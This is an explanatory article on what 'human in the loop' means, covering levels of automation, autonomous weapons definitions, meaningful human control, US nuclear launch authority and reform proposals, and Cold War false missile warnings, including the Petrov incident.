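# Who controls nuclear weapons, airliners and self-driving cars: what the record shows about keeping a human in the loop

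## What counts as human control of a machine?

Human control of a machine is the power of people to determine what the machine does and to correct it when it goes wrong. Control of a lathe or a bicycle is rarely in question, because neither does anything unless somebody works it. Computers, however, fly airliners for most of the journey, sift satellite data for signs of a missile attack and, in some cities, drive cars with nobody at the wheel. Companies and governments often respond to worries about such machines by assuring people that there is a "human in the loop". That phrase can describe a president whose order is required for any missile launch, or someone at a screen who approves whatever the computer proposes. Distinguishing such cases requires a few terms, most of them from engineering.

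### Four steps and ten levels

Almost anything a machine does breaks down into four steps: sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. When a car comes up behind a stopped lorry, something has to detect the shape ahead, recognise it as an obstacle, choose to brake, and press the brakes. A person or a computer can do each step. In an old car the driver does all four. A parking sensor takes over the first two by detecting a wall and beeping faster as it gets closer, but the driver still decides and brakes. Automatic emergency braking handles every step. In many modern airliners the pilot decides and moves a stick, but a computer reads that movement and works out how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

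The best-known scale for describing such divisions comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people steer remote vehicles, arms and sensors on the seabed. No robot of the time could do this work alone, so the report set out ten levels of how much to hand over to the computer. In the version that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single recommendation. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, with less and less requirement to do so. At level 10, it does everything and ignores the person.

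Much of the argument about human control concerns the difference between levels 5 and 6. If the operator is away, a level 5 machine waits, while a level 6 machine proceeds.

Sheridan later said that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. A single scale is misleading because more automation doesn't always mean less human control, even in an ordinary car. Antilock brakes pump the brakes faster than any driver could, which lets the driver still steer while stopping hard.

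In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replaced the single ladder with four, one for each function that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. These are the four steps above under more formal names. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a missile-warning network can be highly automatic in the first two functions and leave the third entirely to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. A driver whose car steers itself has the new job of watching a computer steer, and people doing that job are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

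### In, on and out of the loop

Three coarser terms are common in public debate. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot take an action until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect.

Military lawyers and planners have had to write these distinctions down carefully. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has three definitions that roughly match them, although none uses the word "loop".

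| Position of the human | If the person does nothing | Nearest US weapons category |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The machine does not act | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets that an operator has selected |
| On the loop | The machine acts | Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages targets itself, but the operator can intervene and end the engagement |
| Out of the loop | The machine acts, and nobody could have stopped it in time | Autonomous, with no means of override |

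A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if it finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, brings them to the operator's attention, ranks the ones selected and times the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, because then the machine would be choosing which individual tanks to hit. By this standard, a person can be in the loop even if they only make a single choice from a list that a computer drew up.

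Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised its 2012 text. The change matters less than it might because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) still describes a field in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

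The definitions are also under revision. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, American commanders approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that anticipates a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates the action, to systems in which AI initiates it and a person monitors (a human on the loop). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which may be true of current practice even though the doctrine anticipates a change. In June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive itself. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by the Washington Post.

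Some researchers would drop the phrase "human in the loop" altogether. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that it does for computer systems what "greenwashing" does for polluters. They start from the control circuit, in which sensors send reports to a controller, the controller sends instructions to actuators (the motors and valves that move things), the sensors pick up the result, and the cycle repeats. Sheridan's diagrams of remote-controlled machinery extend such a circuit to include a human operator, who is then literally in the loop. A one-off decision has no return path. For example, a bank that refuses a loan draws on information from many places, but the refusal does not go back to each of them for another try.

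Wilson and colleagues see a second confusion in everyday speech. Keeping someone "in the loop" usually means giving them information without expecting them to act on it, whereas a person in a control loop has the job of changing what happens next. Because the same phrase is used for both, a person who only receives reports can sound like a safeguard.

The criticism applies more to some machines than to others. A pilot holding an altitude by hand keeps checking the instrument and adjusting the controls, so small errors get corrected. Someone who orders a nuclear launch has no such chance to correct a mistake. But the three terms are still usable if they mean only what the table's middle column describes, which is what happens when the person does nothing. Wilson and colleagues themselves say a designer has to settle, among other questions, whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it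 or acts only when instructed.

### Starting, stopping and four senses of control

The power to stop an action is separate from the power to start it, and designers often give them to different people. A train passenger can pull the emergency handle but cannot make the train leave the station. When two officers must turn their keys together to launch a missile, either can prevent the launch by refusing, but neither can launch it alone.

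The American weapons categories follow the same distinction. With a "fire and forget" missile, the operator picks the target and launches, and the missile homes in by itself. The Department of Defense classes this as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even if that person cannot call the missile back. An operator-supervised weapon, by contrast, chooses its own targets once someone switches it on, and the operator can control each engagement only by ending it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

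That last condition is hard to meet at speed. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before entering service. The department exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks, such as incoming missiles, that are time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defence. The exemption makes military sense because these weapons must respond quickly, but it covers the situations in which the supervisor has least time to supervise. Stopping is also not always safe, since an airliner at cruising height cannot halt as a car can at the roadside.

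The word "control" also runs together at least four things that different people can hold.

Human control of a machine can mean four things. The first is the right to decide, which comes from law or rank, and the second is the physical ability to act. An American president has the right to order the use of nuclear weapons, but the missile crew holds the launch keys and may turn them only when ordered. The third is the knowledge and time to decide well. A driver at the wheel has the right and the ability to steer, but if the car hands back control two seconds before a collision, he may not have time to work out where to steer. The fourth is liability, which determines who pays or faces prosecution afterwards, and it can fall on someone who had very little of the other three.

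*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working circuit of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including the ability to intervene often enough. By that test, a legal right to decide gives little control to someone who has no time to use it. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a person and to a level. A passenger in a driverless taxi controls the destination but not the braking.

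### Meaningful human control

No single one of these powers is enough, so campaigners and philosophers looked for a term to cover the right combination and settled on "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the non-governmental organisation Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. Within a year, meaningful human control was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

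Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the term its most influential definition in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is morally responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions for machines. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* requires that any outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand what the system can do and to accept that others may rightly hold that person accountable.

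A computer that reads medical scans meets the tracking condition if its diagnoses change with the things doctors care about, such as the shape of a tumour, and not with the make of the scanner. It meets the tracing condition if some doctor understands its weak points and knows that she is responsible for the diagnosis. Liu and Xu add the practical requirement that a physician who disputes the result must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect without the software being able to overrule it.

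The definition's main advantage over the idea of a human in the loop is that neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A system could meet both conditions with nobody watching it minute by minute, and a clerk who approves every output without understanding any of them would not satisfy the tracing condition.

The standard objection to meaningful human control is that nobody can test for it. Liu and Xu favour the idea but concede that it has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. They also report American complaints that it is subjective and ambiguous. The objection is reasonable, especially for tracking, because an inspector would first need a list of the reasons a machine should respond to, and people disagree about those. Tracing is easier to check, because an inspector can identify the person responsible, review their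 training and measure how many seconds they had to respond. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is hardly more precise.

Vagueness is one obstacle to such rules, and opposition from governments is another. A draft of UN rules required a person to check each target chosen by AI before a strike, which is about as testable as such rules get. American and Russian diplomats had the requirement removed on the last day of the session in September 2026, according to RTVI, which cites the Post's unnamed sources. A review conference in Geneva that November agreed only to continue work for two more years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

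### Who sits where

In a nuclear-armed state, sensors and computers do much of the detecting and sorting, a head of state or government typically decides whether to use the weapons, and crews in missile silos, submarines or bombers carry out the order. The American president needs nobody's consent to give that order. Several governments have pledged to keep human beings in the decision. An airliner's two pilots decide where it goes and share the flying with an autopilot and, on many types, with software that can resist their commands. In a car with Level 2 driver assistance, on an industry scale of 0 to 5, the system steers and controls the speed, while the person behind the wheel must watch the road and remains the driver. In a driverless taxi, which carries only passengers, software does the driving, and a remote worker, perhaps in another city, gives advice when the car requests it.

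## Who can launch nuclear weapons, and who can stop a launch?

Only the president can order American forces to use nuclear weapons, a rule specialists call sole authority. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The fullest public account of how a launch order would travel comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a Princeton researcher and co-founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) estimates how long the steps take, and *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the sequence minute by minute.

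### From warning to launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a launch could start with either the military waking up the president or the president waking up the military.

If Russia fires first, its missiles take about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russian soil, or about 15 from a submarine near the coast. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines within about a minute. Early-warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska then have about three minutes to report whether their confidence in an attack is nil, medium or high. If they judge the warning false, the president normally never hears of it, which gives the teams a very effective way to stop a launch. According to Blair, even the worst American false alarms of the Cold War did not reach the president. But missile tests have multiplied since then, especially in Asia, and Blair reported that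 presidents had been notified several times of an ambiguous threat.

If the warning isn't ruled out as a false alarm, officers connect the president to an emergency conference. The secretaries of defense and state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the national security adviser are all supposed to join. Blair wrote that in exercises and real incidents, some of them failed to join in time, and sometimes none did. When none joined, the president was left alone with the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska that runs the nuclear forces. Advisers who do join can try to dissuade the president, but they can't block an order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

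The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, in as little as 30 seconds. The president may then have six minutes or less to decide. The responses come from the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. After Jimmy Carter complained that its war plans were too dense, planners cut them down to a list that a former aide to Bill Clinton compared to a Denny's breakfast menu (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). The president can always choose to do nothing and wait for the warheads to land, and no subordinate can reverse that choice.

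To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves who is speaking, though people often call it "the nuclear codes". The Pentagon's war room checks it within seconds, then takes a couple of minutes to write and send a launch order shorter than a tweet. The order gives the war plan and launch time, and contains the codes that unlock the weapons and the codes that show the crews it is genuine.

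The officer on duty in the war room, normally a colonel, is the last person who could hold up the whole launch by refusing to send the order. A refusal might only delay the launch, because other command centres hold the same codes and the president could call one of them. The head of Strategic Command is usually less able to stop a launch, because he receives the order at the same time as the crews. Blair thought a cancellation from him would almost certainly arrive too late.

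Crews for the land-based missiles sit underground in pairs. They compare the codes in the order with codes from their safe, enter the number of the war plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a Cold War launch centre where the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both.

A crew's two officers vote to launch by turning their keys. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch them all, so an officer who refuses cancels only one of the five votes. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused, although this assumes that the six make up three whole crews. If four officers in four different crews refused, only one vote would remain, which is too few. Even then, an aircraft that serves as a flying command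 post can launch the missiles if the ground centres cannot.

An officer underground would also have little reason to refuse, because the order comes without an explanation. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalled a night in the Nixon years when his crew took out their keys and strapped themselves into their chairs. Nobody in the bunker knew that the president had gone to bed "under the influence", or that his subordinates had raised the alert without him.

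Blair estimated that as many as 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order, and that submarines could start firing after about fifteen minutes. A submarine launch reportedly needs four officers, including the captain, so a refusal might stop one submarine but not the others. If the order came without an earlier rise in alert level, the submarines would surface to confirm it. Bombers need about eight hours to reach their targets. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

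If the president starts the process, the procedure is the same but there is no deadline. The president calls the duty officer at the Pentagon, reads the code and picks an attack, and "no other official need be involved", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017). General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that in practice officers would ask what was going on and bring in advisers. He could not imagine them replying "You got it, boss", though he admitted it was theoretically possible.

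### How firm are the timings?

Later accounts broadly agree with Blair's figures, but they partly depend on him. Knight-Boyle interviewed Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, and says sending the order takes one minute. She gives two minutes from receipt for land-based missiles and fifteen for submarines, and cites Blair's timeline for the first figure. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, give two and twelve minutes.

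Blair's 2019 timeline is a little slower than the one in his 2018 article. The president gives the order 17 minutes after the Russian launch, and American land-based missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, so the first would launch about five minutes after the order and the last about ten. The briefing takes a minute, and the president has seven minutes, not six, to think and consult.

The official account of the launch process has become less detailed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quoted Blair's launch times and said that the defense secretary might confirm that an order came from the president. The current version omits both points but still includes an estimate, attributed to "some analysts", that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

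The most substantial challenge to Blair's account concerns how the president and advisers use the time available more than how much time they have. It comes from a study of the president's decision time that Congress required and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, carried out. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reject the common picture of a fast track from warning to launch. They expect the president and advisers to go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, with no presumption that they will use nuclear weapons. They also report that officers have rewritten the conference scripts to sound less like an interrogation, that military aides are better prepared to help the president, and that training dwells less on a massive surprise attack.

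Blair thought the pressure persisted. He called it "jamming" the president and quoted General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The two accounts partly agree, because Chambers and colleagues accept that the conference system must also allow a very quick decision if a large attack threatens the missiles in their silos. They consider that case extremely unlikely. Six minutes is therefore a worst case rather than a typical one, but it is also the case in which a mistake would do the most harm.

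### Always and never

None of the locks and keys in this sequence restrains the president. They exist to stop everyone else.

The paired launch keys apply the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together at each critical step. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by higher command. The locks date from the 1960s, but Blair dates their arrival in the strategic forces to 1970 for bombers, 1977 for silo missiles and 1997 for submarines. A rogue crew now lacks the code, but when the president orders a launch, the war room sends the code with the order, and the two officers have been trained to turn their keys. These safeguards therefore don't stop a valid order from a president who is mistaken, drunk or deranged.

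Designers could make an unauthorised launch harder by requiring more codes and more people, but this would also create more ways for a legitimate order to fail, especially after an attack has killed leaders and cut communications. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders it, or they won't deter anybody, and must never work otherwise. He describes the history of nuclear command as "an incremental, almost trial-and-error kind of approach", in which each fix produced side effects that also needed fixing.

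### From Truman to the 2024 guidance

The rule that only the president can order a nuclear strike began as a way to restrain the bomb's use. In July 1945 the secretary of war and General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved the order to use atomic bombs on Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described President Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would soon be ready. Marshall replied by hand that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

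The issue returned in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and the defense secretary, James Forrestal, wanted the military to have custody of the bombs. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The worry was practical as well as constitutional, because the bombs had no locks and whoever held one could use it. That September the National Security Council adopted a paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Knight-Boyle treats this as the first formal statement of sole authority. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on its nuclear employment guidance reaffirms the rule.

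Truman concentrated the launch decision in one person to make nuclear use less likely. His successors kept it there largely because one person can decide quickly. In an interview in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair traced the modern launch procedure to the early 1960s, when ballistic missiles cut the warning time to 30 minutes or less.

For much of the Cold War, though, some military commanders could also decide to use nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and poor communications, so a surprise attack on Washington might have left nobody able to order a reply. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, a practice called pre-delegation. In April 1956 he let air-defence forces use them against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that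 also let certain commanders use them to respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time.

Pre-delegation made retaliation more certain, but it weakened the president's control by giving senior commanders the power that Truman had withheld from the military. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Standing orders code-named Furtherance were more rigid. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Lyndon Johnson had them revised in 1968, after every adviser at a meeting recommended it. The last formal grant of pre-delegated authority that Knight-Boyle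 identifies, for the defence of North American airspace, ended in 1992.

According to Kehler, presidents ended pre-delegation because they gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made it less necessary. But if only the president can order a launch, an enemy has a reason to strike the president first, and the president has a reason to order a launch before communications are cut. The Soviet Union addressed the same problem partly through Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for passing on launch orders.

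### Who decides elsewhere

Most other nuclear states publish little about their procedures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* describes what outsiders know or infer about Russia, China and France. For Britain, India and Pakistan, the table gives the formal arrangements those countries have made public.

| Country | Who decides | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president; the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have access to the codes | Whether all three must take part, though the design is supposed to prevent one person from launching alone |
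| United Kingdom | The prime minister, who also writes a sealed letter to each submarine commander in case an attack destroys the government | What the letters say, since prime ministers keep them secret |
| France | The president alone | How officers would handle an order that they thought unlawful |
| China | The Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chairman alone, who is also the country's president | Which of the two; the main evidence is a military text from 2004, and later reforms may have changed the procedure |
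| India | The prime minister, as head of the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority | Whether the prime minister needs the council's agreement in an emergency |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, which brings together ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister | How much weight the civilians carry against the army |

The British letters are a form of pre-delegation. The prime minister decides in peacetime, and a commander at sea opens the letter only when there is nobody left to ask. Russia may come closest to a two-person rule at the top. But the minister and the general owe their posts to the president, so needing their agreement might not restrain him much.

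### Proposals for a check on the president

The same doubt applies to an American proposal to require the consent of cabinet members. In 2017 the security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that, unless the country is already under attack, the defense secretary should certify that a launch order comes from the president and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in 2025 would have the defense secretary certify both points for a first strike. Blair liked the idea partly because it would help expose a forged order after a cyberattack. The most serious objection is that Congress may have no constitutional power to give unelected officials what amounts to a veto over the commander in chief. Knight-Boyle also doubts that an official the president picked would use such a veto.

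Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would involve Congress instead. Under the 2017 version of their bill, which they reintroduced in 2025, the president could not use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised their first use. The strongest objection is that a vote might take too long if North Korea seemed about to launch, as Blair conceded. He also argued that once Congress had given its authorisation, the president could still make a terrible decision alone. The objection about time has force, but a president who strikes first to forestall an attack is relying on a prediction of what the enemy will do, and if that prediction is wrong, the United States has started the nuclear war it meant to limit.

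Other reformers worry more about a rushed decision to launch than about who authorizes it. They want to end launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Blair wanted to scrap the silo missiles and rely on submarines, which can wait months for instructions. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and his co-author Tom Collina would take the land-based missiles off alert.

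Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up the option. They argue that Russia is less likely to attack the silo missiles if it can't be sure of hitting them before they launch. But they also say that Russia could not destroy the submarines at sea and would remain open to heavy retaliation, which weakens the case for needing to launch the silo missiles within minutes. Weaver's objections to taking missiles off alert are more practical. The missiles' guidance systems are built to run continuously and often fail to restart after maintenance, and in a crisis both sides would race to get their missiles ready again. These problems don't arise if a president leaves the missiles switched on and decides to wait.

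Current policy already allows the president to wait before retaliating. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. She also describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president would choose a response at once but order the military to carry it out hours later. She expects the military to resist this because of doubts about deterrence. Ford, in *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, would keep launch on warning as an option but try to reduce the incentives to use it.

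The remaining safeguard, which needs no new law, is that military personnel must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Two heads of Strategic Command said publicly in 2017 that this would protect the country from an illegal strike. But fewer orders are illegal than people might hope. Military lawyers approve the standard war plans in advance. Weaver says that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to a refusal. And if officers rejected lawful orders because they thought them unwise, they would undermine the civilian control that sole authority was meant to secure.

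Some officials have tried to add an informal check. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to come to him or to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if President Nixon ordered a launch. Milley asked officers to call him in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley could lawfully have blocked an order, and the officers had no duty to wait for them. In April 2026 Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Trump from using the nuclear codes during the Iran crisis. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reported that Newsweek found nothing to corroborate the claim.

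Dumbacher thinks that limits on first use are more likely to be adopted than changes to retaliation, although few members of Congress have signed the current bills. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger. Her constitutional objections apply to almost any requirement that a second person approve a launch. But the argument that a second approval would take too long is much weaker for an unprovoked first strike, because no missiles are on their way and the president can take an hour to convince someone else.

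## What did people do when nuclear warning systems were wrong?

The launch procedure starts with a warning, and Cold War warning systems often gave false warnings of attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reported to the Senate that American command centres held 1,544 routine conference calls about warning data in 1979, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Other things on the ground and in the atmosphere can look like a missile's engine in infrared satellite data. Computers and communication lines also produced false data by themselves. Officers estimated that this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records until June 1980.

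The conference calls had three levels. Duty officers could settle most cases in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had held one by October 1980.

### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

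At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Officers at the command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. NORAD collected the data from all the satellites and radars, and it had no sign of a launch.

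The timeline below combines the senators' account with two documents from that summer. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) is a memorandum from the defense secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) is a NORAD chronology.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Nebraska screen shows 2 missiles, and within seconds 200 |
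| 2 | The duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| Soon after | The screen clears, NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch, and the crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | The Nebraska screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | A screen in the Pentagon's war room shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, and NORAD judges the data false |
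| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers stopped believing the screens long before the incident ended. In *False Missile Alerts*, a later memorandum to Carter, Brown (1980) said that the right people recognised the data as false within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the data because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command centres were seeing different numbers.

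Part of the delay came from the way the centres shared information. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to everyone else, so its officers could report that they saw no attack but could not see what was alarming their colleagues.

The decision to call a threat assessment conference is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That is plausible, but the conference was designed for a possible attack, so it automatically set off protective measures. The Pacific aircraft took off after NORAD had judged the warning false and stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers. The president's flying command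 post taxied into position for take-off and stopped there, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD continually sent test messages to the other centres to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros with 2s at random. This explanation fits the false counts of 200 and 2,020 missiles, but not the 9,000 that had appeared for a few seconds on a screen at the Pentagon's backup centre on 28 May. Brown later wrote to Carter that engineers had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

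The false warning returned on 6 June. NORAD had put its computers back in their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error, and that afternoon Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 6, and the backup centre's showed 2,020. Engineers had installed a program to catch the fault, but it didn't work. Crews again ran to their bombers and started the engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the officers avoided a threat assessment conference this time. Strategic Air Command still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

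The duty controller had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, because aircraft on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines therefore did not mean that anyone believed the warning. A human gave the order, but he had almost nothing to decide under these instructions. After the June alarms, the Air Force changed the instructions so that under most conditions he had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors.

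Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, and the timeline supports them. Nobody told the president that an attack was under way or prepared a launch order. But they noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered how the same people would handle a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real one.

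### The test attack of November 1979

The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a war. Test software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning system, and the same attack appeared at command centres across the country. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion, because the test data moved "inexplicably" into the live display and NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce the failure.

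Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, though the president was not aboard. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed Brown's explanation to Carter on to Brzezinski. It says that officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none. By Brown's account, the officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

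Other accounts are less reassuring than Brown's. The National Security Archive says in the headline to a later collection that NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown also told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews raised their readiness. Brown wrote within days and had access to the people involved, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

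The best-known story about that alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would soon be dead. He was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

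Gates published this account in 1996, repeating what Brzezinski had told him. Brzezinski didn't mention a call in the short note he wrote to Carter that November about the alarm. The hour and the rising numbers fit 3 June 1980 at least as well. Odom wrote that he had listened to that night's conference and found it "eerie". Brzezinski may have received such a call in June, or he may have combined two incidents in his memory.

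Odom had already had one frightening call in October 1979, when a West Coast radar mistook a rocket body falling from orbit for a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon, and reported the launch "with high confidence". According to Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought in Brzezinski and Brown but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom described hearing NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The National Security Archive reports that he argued that autumn against launching missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough".

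### What Petrov decided

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the control centre for the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, south-west of Moscow. A siren sounded and a panel indicated a missile launch from the United States. Warnings of four more followed. Petrov's job was to assess such warnings and report to his superiors, who reported to the general staff. He had little time and no second kind of sensor to rely on.

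Petrov checked other satellites, and their readings matched the first. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the warning could be that reliable in those conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check, and no radar had confirmed the launches. He had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, but the system had reported only five. He reported a false alarm, although he later said that he had put the odds at 50/50. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

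Another officer might have reported an attack, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, partly credits Petrov's background for his decision not to. Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he was standing in that night for a sick colleague. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, met Petrov and believed nobody had conditioned him to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

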